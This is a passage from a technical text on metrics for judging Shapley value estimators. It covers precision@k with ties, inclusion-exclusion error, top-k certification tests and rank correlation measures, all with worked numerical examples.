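There is no need to list the eligible sets. Let $n$ be the number of features whose exact value is strictly above the $k$-th largest, $h$ the number of these in the estimated set, and $t$ the number of estimated members whose exact value equals the $k$-th largest. Then

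$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{h + \min(t,\,k-n)}{k}.$$

In the example, $n$ is 2. An estimated set of C, D and E has $h = 0$ and $t = 3$, but only one tied feature can count, so the set scores 1/3.

Ties raise the expected precision of a random guess. In this example, a random set of three features contains on average one of the two leading features, and it contains at least one of the three tied features with probability 0.95. The expected precision is therefore (1 + 0.95)/3 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 without ties, and the chance correction should use 0.65.

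Computed values that are mathematically equal often differ in the last digits, so the program needs a small tolerance, fixed in advance, for treating them as tied. Estimates can also be tied, as in the equal split from the previous section, which gives every feature the same estimate. Its top set depends only on how the program breaks ties. Breaking them at random gives the equal split the chance score on average, while following the dataset's column order can give it a score anywhere from the lowest possible value to 1.

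### How costly a wrong member is

Kolpaczki and colleagues call the share of correct members ratio precision and compare it with two other measures. One of them, binary precision, is 1 if the estimated set is eligible and 0 otherwise. Its average over many runs estimates the probability of getting the whole set right. The average ratio precision doesn't determine this probability. In a game with at least ten features, an average precision@5 of 0.9 means an average of half a wrong member per run. Half of the runs could have one wrong member each, or a tenth could have five.

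The inclusion-exclusion error, which Kolpaczki and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Kariyappa and colleagues, measures how much a mistake matters. Let $\phi_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest exact value. The error is the smallest $\varepsilon \geq 0$ for which every member of the estimated set has an exact value of at least $\phi_{(k)} - \varepsilon$ and every feature outside it has one of at most $\phi_{(k)} + \varepsilon$. Equivalently,

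$$\rho = \max\Bigl(0,\;\; \phi_{(k)} - \min_{i \in \hat T_k}\phi_i,\;\; \max_{j \notin \hat T_k}\phi_j - \phi_{(k)}\Bigr).$$

The second term is large if the set includes a feature that is far too weak, and the third is large if the set omits a very strong one. The error is zero exactly when the set is eligible. Suppose A to F now have exact values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, and $k$ is again 3.

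| Estimated set | Binary precision | Ratio precision | Inclusion-exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 0 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| A, B, F | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| B, C, D | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

The three sets with a ratio precision of 0.67 range from one with a negligible mistake, D in place of C, to one omitting the most important feature. The inclusion-exclusion error measures only the largest mistake, so in the last two rows a set with two correct members gets the same error as a set with none. It also has the units of the model's output, so, like raw MSE, it cannot be compared between games. Reporting it with ratio precision covers both the number of mistakes and the size of the largest.

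### The gap at the boundary

How hard it is to find the top set depends mainly on the gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest exact values. In the last example, the gap between C and D is 0.01, so small errors can swap them. With $k = 4$, the relevant gap would be the 0.18 between D and E, and the same estimates would usually give the right set. A fixed $k$ of 5 makes some instances easy and others nearly impossible. Storing the gap with each instance lets us see whether low precision comes from large errors or from near-ties.

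For estimators that average independent rounds, we can calculate how often two features swap places. Suppose feature $i$ belongs to the top set, feature $j$ does not, and each round produces one marginal contribution for each of them, with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. After $M$ rounds, the difference between the two estimates has a mean of $\phi_i - \phi_j$ and a variance of $\sigma_{ij}^2/M$, where

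$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}_{ij}.$$

$\text{Cov}_{ij}$ is the covariance of the two contributions within a round. If $M$ is large enough for the difference to be roughly normal, the probability that the estimates come out in the wrong order is

$$P(\hat\phi_i \leq \hat\phi_j) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

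Suppose the gap is 0.1, every feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 rounds. If the contributions are independent, $\sigma_{ij}$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and the probability of a swap is $\Phi(-0.71)$, or about 0.24. If their correlation is 0.8, $\sigma_{ij}^2$ falls from 2 to 0.4, and the probability falls to $\Phi(-1.58)$, or about 0.06.

| Correlation | $\sigma_{ij}^2$ | Probability of a swap | Expected MSE |
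|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 3.6 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The expected MSE is the same in every row because, as the previous section showed, it depends only on the variances. Positively correlated errors improve top-k precision because they tend to shift both estimates in the same direction, which preserves their order. This is one reason a low MSE doesn't guarantee high top-k precision.

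More rounds also help, but the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. Reducing the probability of a swap to 5% takes about 541 rounds with independent contributions and 108 with a correlation of 0.8.

### Sampling for comparability

Kolpaczki and colleagues designed CMCS to produce positive correlations. All features share one coalition per round, so any two are compared on the same coalition. To isolate the effect, they tested several sampling schemes. The inclusion-exclusion error was highest when each feature had an independent coalition, lower when the coalitions in a round had the same size, and lower still when they were identical. Reusing the value of the shared coalition brought the largest improvement.

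They conjecture that the correlation is usually positive when contributions depend on coalition size, but it can be negative. In the three-feature game, the top two are features 1 and 3, and the closest competitor is feature 2. The variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$ for features 3 and 2 is 7 with independent coalitions, 9 with random orders and 10.5 with CMCS. A round of CMCS takes four evaluations instead of the six needed with independent coalitions, but its larger variance cancels this saving for features 3 and 2, because $10.5 \times 4 = 7 \times 6$.

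Kolpaczki and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 extends the calculation from one pair to the whole set. A set of $k$ features is acceptable if its inclusion-exclusion error is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. The estimator returns a given acceptable set with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the swap probabilities over all pairs of one feature in the set and one outside it. Adding these lower bounds over all acceptable sets gives a lower bound on the probability of an acceptable result. The theorem assumes independent rounds, unbiased estimates and normally distributed differences.

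The proof uses the fact that the estimator returns a given set whenever every member's estimate exceeds every outsider's. It then bounds the probability that at least one member-outsider pair is in the wrong order by the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs.

This sum makes the bound loose when many outsiders are close to the weakest member. Suppose three outsiders each lie 0.1 below the weakest member, all other features are far away, and the errors are independent as in the worked case. The bound on the probability of a correct set is $1 - 3 \times 0.24 = 0.28$, while the actual probability is about 0.55. The theorem therefore shows that larger gaps, more rounds and positive correlations make the task easier, but it is less useful for predicting a precision score.

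### Certifying a top-k set

In a benchmark, we can check an estimated top-k set against the exact values. A user who has only the estimates can use their variances to show that the set is probably right. Goldwasser and Hooker developed tests for this.

The basic procedure compares every feature in the estimated set with every feature outside it and certifies the set only if every comparison is significant at a chosen error rate $\alpha$. Each test accounts for the apparent winner having been selected using the same data. When the closest competitor is the hardest to rule out, the test requires the difference between the two estimates, divided by its standard error, to exceed the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile of the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for $\alpha = 0.1$. A stricter version also certifies the order of the features.

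Many explanations fail such a test. For a neural network on the German Credit dataset, Goldwasser and Hooker could not certify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at $\alpha = 0.05$.

Drawing more samples and testing again until the result is significant raises the error rate, because every new test is another chance of a false positive. StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP, which Goldwasser and Hooker introduced in the same paper, address this problem in different ways.

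**StableSHAP** samples separate coalitions for each feature. If a comparison between features $i$ and $j$ fails, it discards the samples for these two features, estimates how many new ones would make the observed difference significant, and draws that many, possibly with a small margin. With equal sample sizes, the number per feature is

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\bigl(s_i^2+s_j^2\bigr),$$

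where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the normal quantile and $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ are the sample variances of the contributions. An observed difference of 0.1 with variances of 1 calls for 541 samples per feature at $\alpha = 0.1$. Features that are clearly in or out need few samples. For one input from the Adult dataset, StableSHAP never went beyond the initial 100 samples for marital status, which led by a wide margin.

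**SPRT-SHAP** uses KernelSHAP and keeps all its samples, because discarding them is impractical when each coalition informs every feature's estimate. It replaces the ordinary test with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945 for data that arrive in stages. This test can stop at any time, but it requires stronger evidence to do so. It compares how well the data fit the observed order and the opposite order, and accepts the observed order when the likelihood ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\beta$ is the tolerated rate of missed detections. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the ratio must reach 8.

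Goldwasser and Hooker tested both methods on neural networks for five datasets with 12 to 30 features. They explained 30 inputs per dataset, ran each method 50 times per input, and recorded the share of runs that certified a wrong result. The next table gives the highest share among the 30 inputs, as a range over the five datasets.

| Certified set | $\alpha$ | StableSHAP | SPRT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
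| Top 2 | 0.1 | 2–6% | 0% |
| Top 2 | 0.2 | 0–16% | 0–2% |
| Top 5 | 0.1 | 4–10% | 0% |
| Top 5 | 0.2 | 4–20% | 0–8% |

No rate exceeds its limit, and these rates are for the worst of 30 inputs, so typical rates must be lower. SPRT-SHAP makes fewer errors but often fails to reach a decision. When it also had to certify the order of the top five, it ran out of budget on some inputs in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and $\alpha$.

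Both tests treat the estimates of different features as independent. If the errors are positively correlated, the tests overstate the variance of the difference and are too cautious, while negative correlation makes them too lenient. KernelSHAP's estimates are somewhat correlated, and Goldwasser and Hooker found their procedures slightly conservative in practice.

StableSHAP's retries also increase the chance of a wrong certificate, even though discarding old samples makes successive tests independent. If two features are nearly tied, each attempt at $\alpha = 0.1$ has a probability of about 0.05 of certifying the wrong order and the same probability of certifying the right one. Over three attempts, the probability of a wrong certificate rises to about 0.14. StableSHAP's error rates already reached 10% and 20% in the experiments, which leaves little margin for harder cases.

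The experiments also treated the most common result across runs as correct. This is reasonable for unbiased estimators, but a benchmark with exact values gives a stricter test. Such a benchmark should report how often a method certifies a set as well as how often the certified sets are wrong, because a method that never certifies anything has an error rate of zero.

### Certifying up to a tolerance

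Sampling cannot certify the exact top-$k$ set if the features ranked $k$ and $k+1$ have equal Shapley values. Kariyappa and colleagues' SHAP@K algorithm instead guarantees an inclusion-exclusion error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, assuming normally distributed estimates. After initially sampling all features, it repeatedly samples two features, one inside the current top $k$ and one outside it, choosing the pair whose confidence intervals overlap most. It stops when no overlap exceeds $\varepsilon$.

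Kolpaczki and colleagues measured how many evaluations this takes for the top five features with $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ and $\delta = 0.01$. They compared CMCS@K, which uses CMCS in the initial phase, with a version of SHAP@K based on permutation sampling. The table shows averages over 200 runs for their three local explanation games and one game that divides a model's overall accuracy among its features.

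| Game | $d$ | SHAP@K | CMCS@K | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 626,346 | 568,261 | 16,384 |
| ImageNet | 14 | 135,851 | 108,267 | 16,384 |
| Adult | 14 | 18,464 | 14,406 | 16,384 |
| German Credit (accuracy) | 20 | 21,939 | 16,437 | 1,048,576 |

CMCS@K needs fewer evaluations than SHAP@K in all four games. On the film reviews, however, it needs 35 times as many as computing the exact Shapley values by enumeration, while on German Credit certification takes less than 2% of the evaluations that enumeration would. Kolpaczki and colleagues attribute the high averages on some local games to large differences in difficulty between instances, as would be expected if some instances have very small gaps at the boundary. A certification run on a small game should stop at $2^d$ evaluations, because enumeration gives the exact top set with that many.

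## Spearman rank correlation

Spearman correlation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, compares the order of all $d$ features, whereas precision@k covers only the top of the ranking. A score of 1 means the exact and estimated orders are identical, −1 means they are opposite, and a random order scores 0 on average for any number of features. Ancona and colleagues reported Spearman correlation together with root-mean-squared error in 2019. They used the error to measure how far off the attributions were and the correlation to check whether the features were in the right order.

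Let $r_i$ be the rank of feature $i$ by exact value, with 1 for the largest, and $\hat r_i$ its rank by estimate. Both sets of ranks have the mean $\bar r = (d+1)/2$. Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(\hat r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

Without ties, each set of ranks contains the numbers 1 to $d$ once, so both sums under the root equal $d(d^2-1)/12$. The numerator is this amount minus half the sum of squared rank differences, which gives a shortcut:

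$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i-\hat r_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

In the three-feature game, the exact values 6, 1 and 2 have ranks 1, 3 and 2. The estimates 5.5, 2 and 1.5 have ranks 1, 2 and 3. The rank differences are 0, 1 and −1, and their squares sum to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

### Ties and constant estimates

Features with equal values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. If features A to D have exact values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, their ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Suppose an estimator returns 0.5, 0.31, 0.29 and 0, which have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 0.949, although the estimator put no pair of features in the wrong order.

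The shortcut formula is wrong when there are ties, and here it would give 0.950. The documentation of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, has an example with one tie that is convenient for testing other software. The correlation between (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 6, 7, 8, 7) is 0.8208, while the shortcut gives 0.825. This test is worth running on any library whose documentation gives the shortcut formula, such as metrax.

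If all estimates are equal, their ranks are equal and the formula becomes 0/0. This happens with the equal split, and with a tree proxy that finds no split in a small sample and so assigns zero to every feature. SciPy then returns "not a number" and a warning. Dropping these runs from the average would reward an estimator for failing to rank the features. A fairer rule is to score them 0, the average result of breaking the ties at random. If the exact values are all equal, there is no ranking to recover, so one should exclude the instance for every method and report how many instances were excluded.

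### What a swap costs

The formula uses only ranks, so swapping two neighbours in the exact ranking lowers the correlation by the same amount wherever they are. For example, suppose eight features have exact values of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.002 and 0.001. One estimator swaps the values of the first two features, and another swaps those of the last two. The squared rank differences sum to 2 for each estimator, so both have a correlation of $1 - 12/504 = 0.976$.

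| Error | MSE | Precision@1 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two exchanged | $5.6\times10^{-3}$ | 0 | 0.976 |
| Bottom two exchanged | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 0.976 |

The first estimator names the wrong feature as most important, and its MSE is 22,500 times that of the second. Hardly any reader would notice the second estimator's mistake.

Such small mistakes add up when many features are negligible. Suppose an estimator ranks the important features perfectly but puts the $q$ least important ones in random order. Its expected score is

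$$\mathbb{E}[\rho] = 1 - \frac{q(q^2-1)}{d(d^2-1)} \approx 1 - \left(\frac{q}{d}\right)^3.$$

With 101 features, randomly ordering the last 20 in an otherwise correct ranking lowers the expected Spearman correlation from 1 to only 0.99, but randomly ordering the last 80 lowers it to 0.50. Fumagalli and colleagues suspect that PolySHAP's Spearman scores are weak on games with 60 or more features mainly because of features with low absolute Shapley values.

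### Exact values of zero

If the $q$ negligible features have exact values of zero, they are tied in the true ranking. An estimator that assigns them slightly different values can't reach a score of 1. Even if it ranks everything else correctly, its score is

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{q(q^2-1)}{d(d^2-1)}}.$$

The order of the estimates within the tied group doesn't matter here, because all its members have the same true rank. When 80 of the 101 features have a true value of zero, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.71.

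Whether an estimator is subject to this ceiling depends little on its accuracy. Permutation sampling assigns exactly zero to a feature that never changes the game's value, because every marginal contribution is zero. KernelSHAP usually assigns it a small nonzero value, because in a limited sample of coalitions the feature's presence correlates by chance with the errors of the linear fit. On a game with 80 such features, permutation sampling could score 1 and KernelSHAP 0.71 even if both ranked the other 21 features perfectly.

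Rounding errors in the exact values, such as $10^{-17}$ instead of 0, also matter because they break the ties in the true ranking.

| Exact values of the 80 features, as stored | Their estimates | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | All 0 | 1 |
| All 0 | Tiny and different | 0.71 |
| Rounding errors | All 0 | 0.71 |
| Rounding errors | Tiny and different | 0.50 on average |

In the last row, the score compares the estimator's noise with the computer's rounding errors, so its variation from run to run is uninformative. Larger noise also distorts the ranking by moving irrelevant features past those with small but real effects.

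### Remedies for negligible features

The simplest remedy is to set to zero all exact and estimated values whose magnitude is below a stated tolerance before ranking them. The tolerance should depend on the size of the exact values, for example 1% of the largest absolute one. In the eight-feature example this is 0.004, so the last two features are tied in both rankings and exchanging them does not lower the score. A zero-valued feature with a large estimate still lowers the score, as it should. However, a tiny error can move a value across the tolerance. Repeating the calculation with half and twice the tolerance shows whether this matters.

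Another option is to compute Spearman correlation only over features whose exact values exceed the tolerance. The selection must use the exact values, so that every method is scored on the same features. This restriction removes the noise completely, but it hides a serious error, because an estimator could assign the largest value to an irrelevant feature and still score 1.

**Kendall's tau** counts pairs of features instead of squaring rank differences. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the version called tau-b is

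$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}},$$

where $T_1$ is the number of pairs tied only in the exact values and $T_2$ the number tied only in the estimates. Tau-b accounts for ties but doesn't remove the ceiling. With 80 zeros among 101 features and untied estimates, it can't exceed 0.61, which is lower than the limit for Spearman correlation. Dividing $C-D$ by $C+D$ leaves tied pairs out altogether and raises the ceiling to 1. Lightning AI's *Kendall Rank Corr. Coef* calls this ratio tau-a, although the usual tau-a divides by the number of all pairs, so a report should give the formula and not just the name.

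**Weighted tau** gives more weight to pairs near the top. A common weight for a pair of features with ranks $r_i$ and $r_j$ is $1/r_i + 1/r_j$. The weights can also come from the attributions. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) uses such weights in versions of Kendall's and Spearman's measures to find instances with similar explanations.

**TauAP** comes from research on search engines. For each feature after the first in the estimated ranking, it calculates the share of higher-ranked features that truly belong above it. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. The original version assumes no ties, but Urbano and Marrero, in *Correlation Coefficients for Information Retrieval*, provide versions that handle them.

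**Rank-biased overlap** is a weighted average of precision@k over every $k$, with each weight $p$ times the previous one. It runs from 0 to 1, and a random order scores above 0 on average (0.49 with eight features, $p = 0.9$ and weights that sum to 1).

The next table applies these measures to the two exchanges in the eight-feature example.

| Measure | Top two exchanged | Bottom two exchanged |
|---|---|---|
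| Spearman | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Spearman, values below 0.004 set to zero | 0.976 | 1 |
| Spearman, six largest features only | 0.943 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Weighted tau | 0.842 | 0.972 |
| TauAP | 0.714 | 0.959 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0.824 | 0.987 |

One can also treat everything outside the top $k$ as tied. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) does this to compare explanation methods. Each feature outside the top $k$ gets the average of the remaining ranks, $(d+k+1)/2$, and the score falls as the sum of the absolute rank differences grows. With eight features and $k = 3$, the last five all have rank 6, so their order doesn't affect the score. If a tie crosses the top-$k$ boundary, the study breaks it alphabetically by column name, so renaming a column could change the score.

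The choice among rank measures may affect conclusions less than the choice between rank and error measures. Kara, in *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, ranked six ways of handling data with a rare class by how much they distorted SHAP values. The rankings from any two rank-based measures had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.47, so they agreed on the order of at least 11 of the 15 pairs of treatments. The rankings from absolute and squared errors correlated weakly or even negatively with these.

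For a benchmark, rounding with a stated tolerance is a good default because it keeps all features and gives scores comparable with ordinary Spearman scores. Weighted tau is more suitable if the order of the top features matters most.

### Signed or absolute values

As with precision@k, we can rank features by signed or absolute value. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) ranks them by absolute SHAP value to compare two explanation methods. In the loan example from the previous section, the choice again determines which estimator scores higher. Estimator A scores 1 on signed values and 0.4 on absolute ones, while estimator B scores 0.8 on both.

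Negligible features come last in a ranking by absolute value, but in a ranking by signed value they fall in the middle, between the features that raised the prediction and those that lowered it. The strongest negative contributions are at the bottom of a signed ranking, so a measure that gives more weight to the top would give them little weight. Such measures are therefore better suited to rankings by absolute value.

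Ranking features by the absolute values of their attributions ignores sign errors. An estimator that reversed the sign of every Shapley value would score 1 on absolute values and −1 on signed ones. Signed Spearman correlation, unlike signed precision@k, doesn't depend on which class of a binary classifier we explain, because switching classes flips every sign, which reverses both rankings and leaves their correlation unchanged. Signed values are therefore the better default for comparing complete attributions.

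### Pearson correlation

Some studies of estimators report the Pearson correlation between the values themselves. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) computes it for each instance and notes that adding a constant to all estimates or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. The paper therefore also reports a normalised error, the square root of the relative MSE, to check the magnitudes.

Spearman correlation does not change when the estimates change but keep the same order, whereas MSE depends on the size of the errors. The next table shows this for the three-feature game, whose exact values are 6, 1 and 2.

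| Estimates | Origin | MSE | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 2, 4 | Exact values doubled | 13.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5, 2, 2.5 | Halfway to the equal split | 1.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, −1, 0 | Single order 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 7, 2, 0 | Single order 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 5.5, 2, 1.5 | Average of two orders | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The estimates with the lowest MSE share the lowest Spearman score. Requiring the estimates to add up to the correct sum rules out doubling here, but it doesn't rule out the second row, where every estimate has moved halfway toward the average of 3.

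*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an iterative version of KernelSHAP with a penalty on large updates. When the sum of the estimates is fixed, this penalty pulls them toward the equal split, and Pearson correlation would not reveal a uniform pull. Fan and colleagues chose Pearson correlation because estimates from different methods lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other, but the slope of such a line can differ from 1.

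They measured agreement with KernelSHAP rather than accuracy against exact values, and found average correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 for local explanations. Errors in the KernelSHAP reference lower such correlations too. If the exact values vary across features with variance $V$ and the reference has independent errors with variance $s^2$, even perfect estimates have a Pearson correlation of only about

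$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/V}}.$$

If the errors are half as large as the spread of the exact values, this is 0.89. Noise in the reference values also changes the ranks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.61 on restaurant and business reviews for a network trained to predict Shapley values directly. Its reference is a sampled approximation, so the 0.61 reflects errors in both the network's predictions and the reference.

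An advantage of Pearson correlation over Spearman correlation is that negligible features hardly affect it. In the eight-feature example, swapping the top two lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.84, while swapping the bottom two leaves it above 0.9999. The drawback is that one dominant feature can keep the correlation high when the others are in the wrong order.

### Few features, coarse scores

Without ties, the sum of squared rank differences is even, so scores can change only in steps of $12/(d(d^2-1))$. The table also gives the standard deviation of the score for a random order, $1/\sqrt{d-1}$.

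| $d$ | Smallest step | Standard deviation of a random order's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 0.0044 | 0.28 |
| 101 | 0.000012 | 0.10 |

With three features, the Spearman correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and half of all random orders score at least 0.5. With eight features, about one random order in ten does. A high score on a small game can therefore be due to chance, even when the same score on a large game would be strong evidence that the estimator ranks features well.

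Averaging over many runs makes it possible to measure smaller differences in Spearman correlation. With ten features, the correlation from a single run can change only in steps of 0.012. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports Spearman correlation together with MSE for games of this size, and uses 100 replications. However, an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. For 30 instances with eight features, a mean of 0.976 could come from one harmless swap of adjacent ranks in every instance, or from 29 perfect rankings and one with a correlation of 0.29.

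### One correlation per instance

We should compute the correlation separately for each run on each instance and then average the correlations. If we pool the features of all instances into one list, the ranking also reflects which instances have large Shapley values overall.

Suppose one instance has exact values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and another has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An estimator that returns each set in reverse order has a Spearman correlation of −1 on each. If we pool the six features, its score is 0.54, because it still gives the first instance larger values than the second. The equal split returns 0.5 for every feature of the first instance and 0.2 for every feature of the second. Its score is undefined on each instance, but its pooled score is even higher, at 0.88.

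This mistake is easy to make in software. Suppose the exact values and the estimates are stored as two tables with one row per instance. SciPy's Spearman function pools all the values with `axis=None`. By default, it correlates columns, which shows how each feature's values vary across instances. A loop that passes the function one matching row from each table at a time gives the intended scores.

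Some statisticians apply the Fisher transformation, $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, before averaging correlations because it makes their distribution closer to normal. It is unsuitable here because good estimators often rank the players in small games perfectly. This gives $\rho = 1$, where the transformation is infinite, but the plain mean can still be used.

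## Choosing a metric when the three disagree

Three estimators can each score best on a different metric, even on a single instance. The following game has eight features, and all three estimators return values that correctly sum to 26.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Estimator A | 10 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
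| Estimator B | 11 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Estimator C | 14 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

The next table shows their scores, with the best in each column in bold.

| | MSE | Precision@2 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | **0.10** | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Estimator B | 0.30 | **1** | 0.52 |
| Estimator C | 3.25 | 0.5 | **0.98** |

Estimator A has the lowest MSE because none of its errors is larger than 0.6. However, the exact values of features 2 and 3 differ by only 1, so errors of −0.6 and 0.6 swap their order and wrongly put feature 3 in the top two.

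Estimator B makes larger errors, but they don't affect the top two features. It overestimates feature 1, which is first anyway, and underestimates feature 3, which is third anyway. It also reverses the order of the last five features, which contributes only 0.40 to a total squared error of 2.40 but causes the entire loss in Spearman correlation.

Estimator C overestimates feature 1 by 4 and underestimates feature 2 by 3, so its MSE is more than 30 times that of A. Its only ranking mistake is swapping features 2 and 3, which lowers its Spearman correlation slightly.

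The winner also depends on the settings of each metric. Estimator B leads on top-k precision only for $k = 2$:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Estimator B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Estimator C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman correlation depends in the same way on the tolerance below which we set values to zero. A tolerance of 1% of the largest exact value leaves the three estimators in the same order. A tolerance of 10% sets the last five features to zero in every ranking, so B scores 1 and A and C both score 0.97.

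### How small an MSE guarantees the right order

The metrics can disagree only while the errors are large compared with the gaps between exact values. Suppose feature $i$ exceeds feature $j$ by a gap $g$. To put them in the wrong order, an estimator must lower $i$ and raise $j$ by at least $g$ in total. The way to do this with the smallest squared error is to move each by $g/2$, which costs $g^2/2$. If the sum of squared errors over all features is below this amount, the two cannot change places. The estimated top-$k$ set is therefore certain to be correct if

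$$\text{MSE} < \frac{g^2}{2d},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest exact values. With the smallest gap between any two neighbours instead, the same condition guarantees a perfect ranking.

In the worked case, the second- and third-largest Shapley values differ by 1, so any MSE below 0.0625 guarantees the correct top two. Estimator A's MSE is just above this limit. The smallest gap between consecutive values is 0.1, so guaranteeing the full order requires an MSE below 0.000625, a hundred times smaller. As the budget grows, an estimator will therefore often find the top features long before it ranks the negligible ones correctly.

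A small enough MSE guarantees perfect top-k precision and rank correlation, but estimates with a perfect ranking can have an arbitrarily large MSE, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

### Disagreements in the PolySHAP results

Fumagalli and colleagues found that methods differed less clearly in precision@5 than in MSE, which they attribute to the regression objective. The guarantee above suggests another reason. The next table gives average MSEs on the Housing game with paired sampling. The last column shows how large the gap at the boundary must be before a method is certain to find the top five on an instance with that MSE.

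| Method | MSE on Housing | Gap that guarantees the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.052 |
| KernelSHAP | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0094 |
| PolySHAP with triples | $4.0\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0008 |

If the fifth and sixth values differ by 0.06, all three methods have a precision@5 of 1, although their MSEs differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Precision@5 cannot distinguish between methods that are all accurate enough to identify the top five values. This is consistent with the very good precision@5 scores on small tabular games.

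The metrics disagreed more sharply in the four games with 60 or more features. With standard (unpaired) sampling, PolySHAP did very well on precision@5, but the baselines clearly outperformed it on Spearman correlation. This result led Fumagalli and colleagues to the conjecture, mentioned in the previous section, that low-valued features are mainly responsible.

This may be because permutation sampling estimates negligible features almost exactly, while a regression usually gives them some error. Suppose a game has five important features and 55 minor ones. One method has errors of about 0.5 on the important features and 0.01 on the minor ones, and another has errors of about 0.15 on all of them. Both have an MSE of about 0.02, but the second would tend to have higher top-5 precision because it orders the important features better, and the first would tend to have a higher Spearman correlation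 because it orders the minor ones better.

Three analyses of the stored estimates would test the conjecture without any new game evaluations.

The simplest is to divide the loss in Spearman correlation among the features. Without ties,

$$1 - \rho = \sum_i \frac{6\,(r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

so each feature has its own share, and we can add up the shares of the features with low exact values. Low-valued features will account for much of the loss under any method if they are numerous. The relevant comparison is therefore between PolySHAP and a baseline: the conjecture predicts that most of the difference in their losses comes from the low-valued features. In the worked case, the squared rank differences of the last five features sum to 40 for estimator B and 0 for C, while those of the first three sum to 0 and 2. The last five therefore explain more than the whole of C's lead.

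However, ranks depend on each other. If an estimator places one irrelevant feature near the top, it pushes down every feature below it, so features with accurate estimates account for some of the lost correlation. To avoid this problem, we replace the low-valued features' estimates with their exact values in both methods' results, recompute the correlations, and then do the same with the high-valued features instead. If only the first substitution removes PolySHAP's disadvantage, the conjecture is right. In the worked case, the first substitution raises B's correlation from 0.52 to 1 and leaves C's at 0.98.

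The remaining analysis is to recompute the rank correlations after setting values below a chosen tolerance to zero. This shows whether PolySHAP's lower correlations come from tiny differences among features that a reader would consider equally unimportant. If PolySHAP still trails at several tolerances, its errors also affect the ranking of important features.

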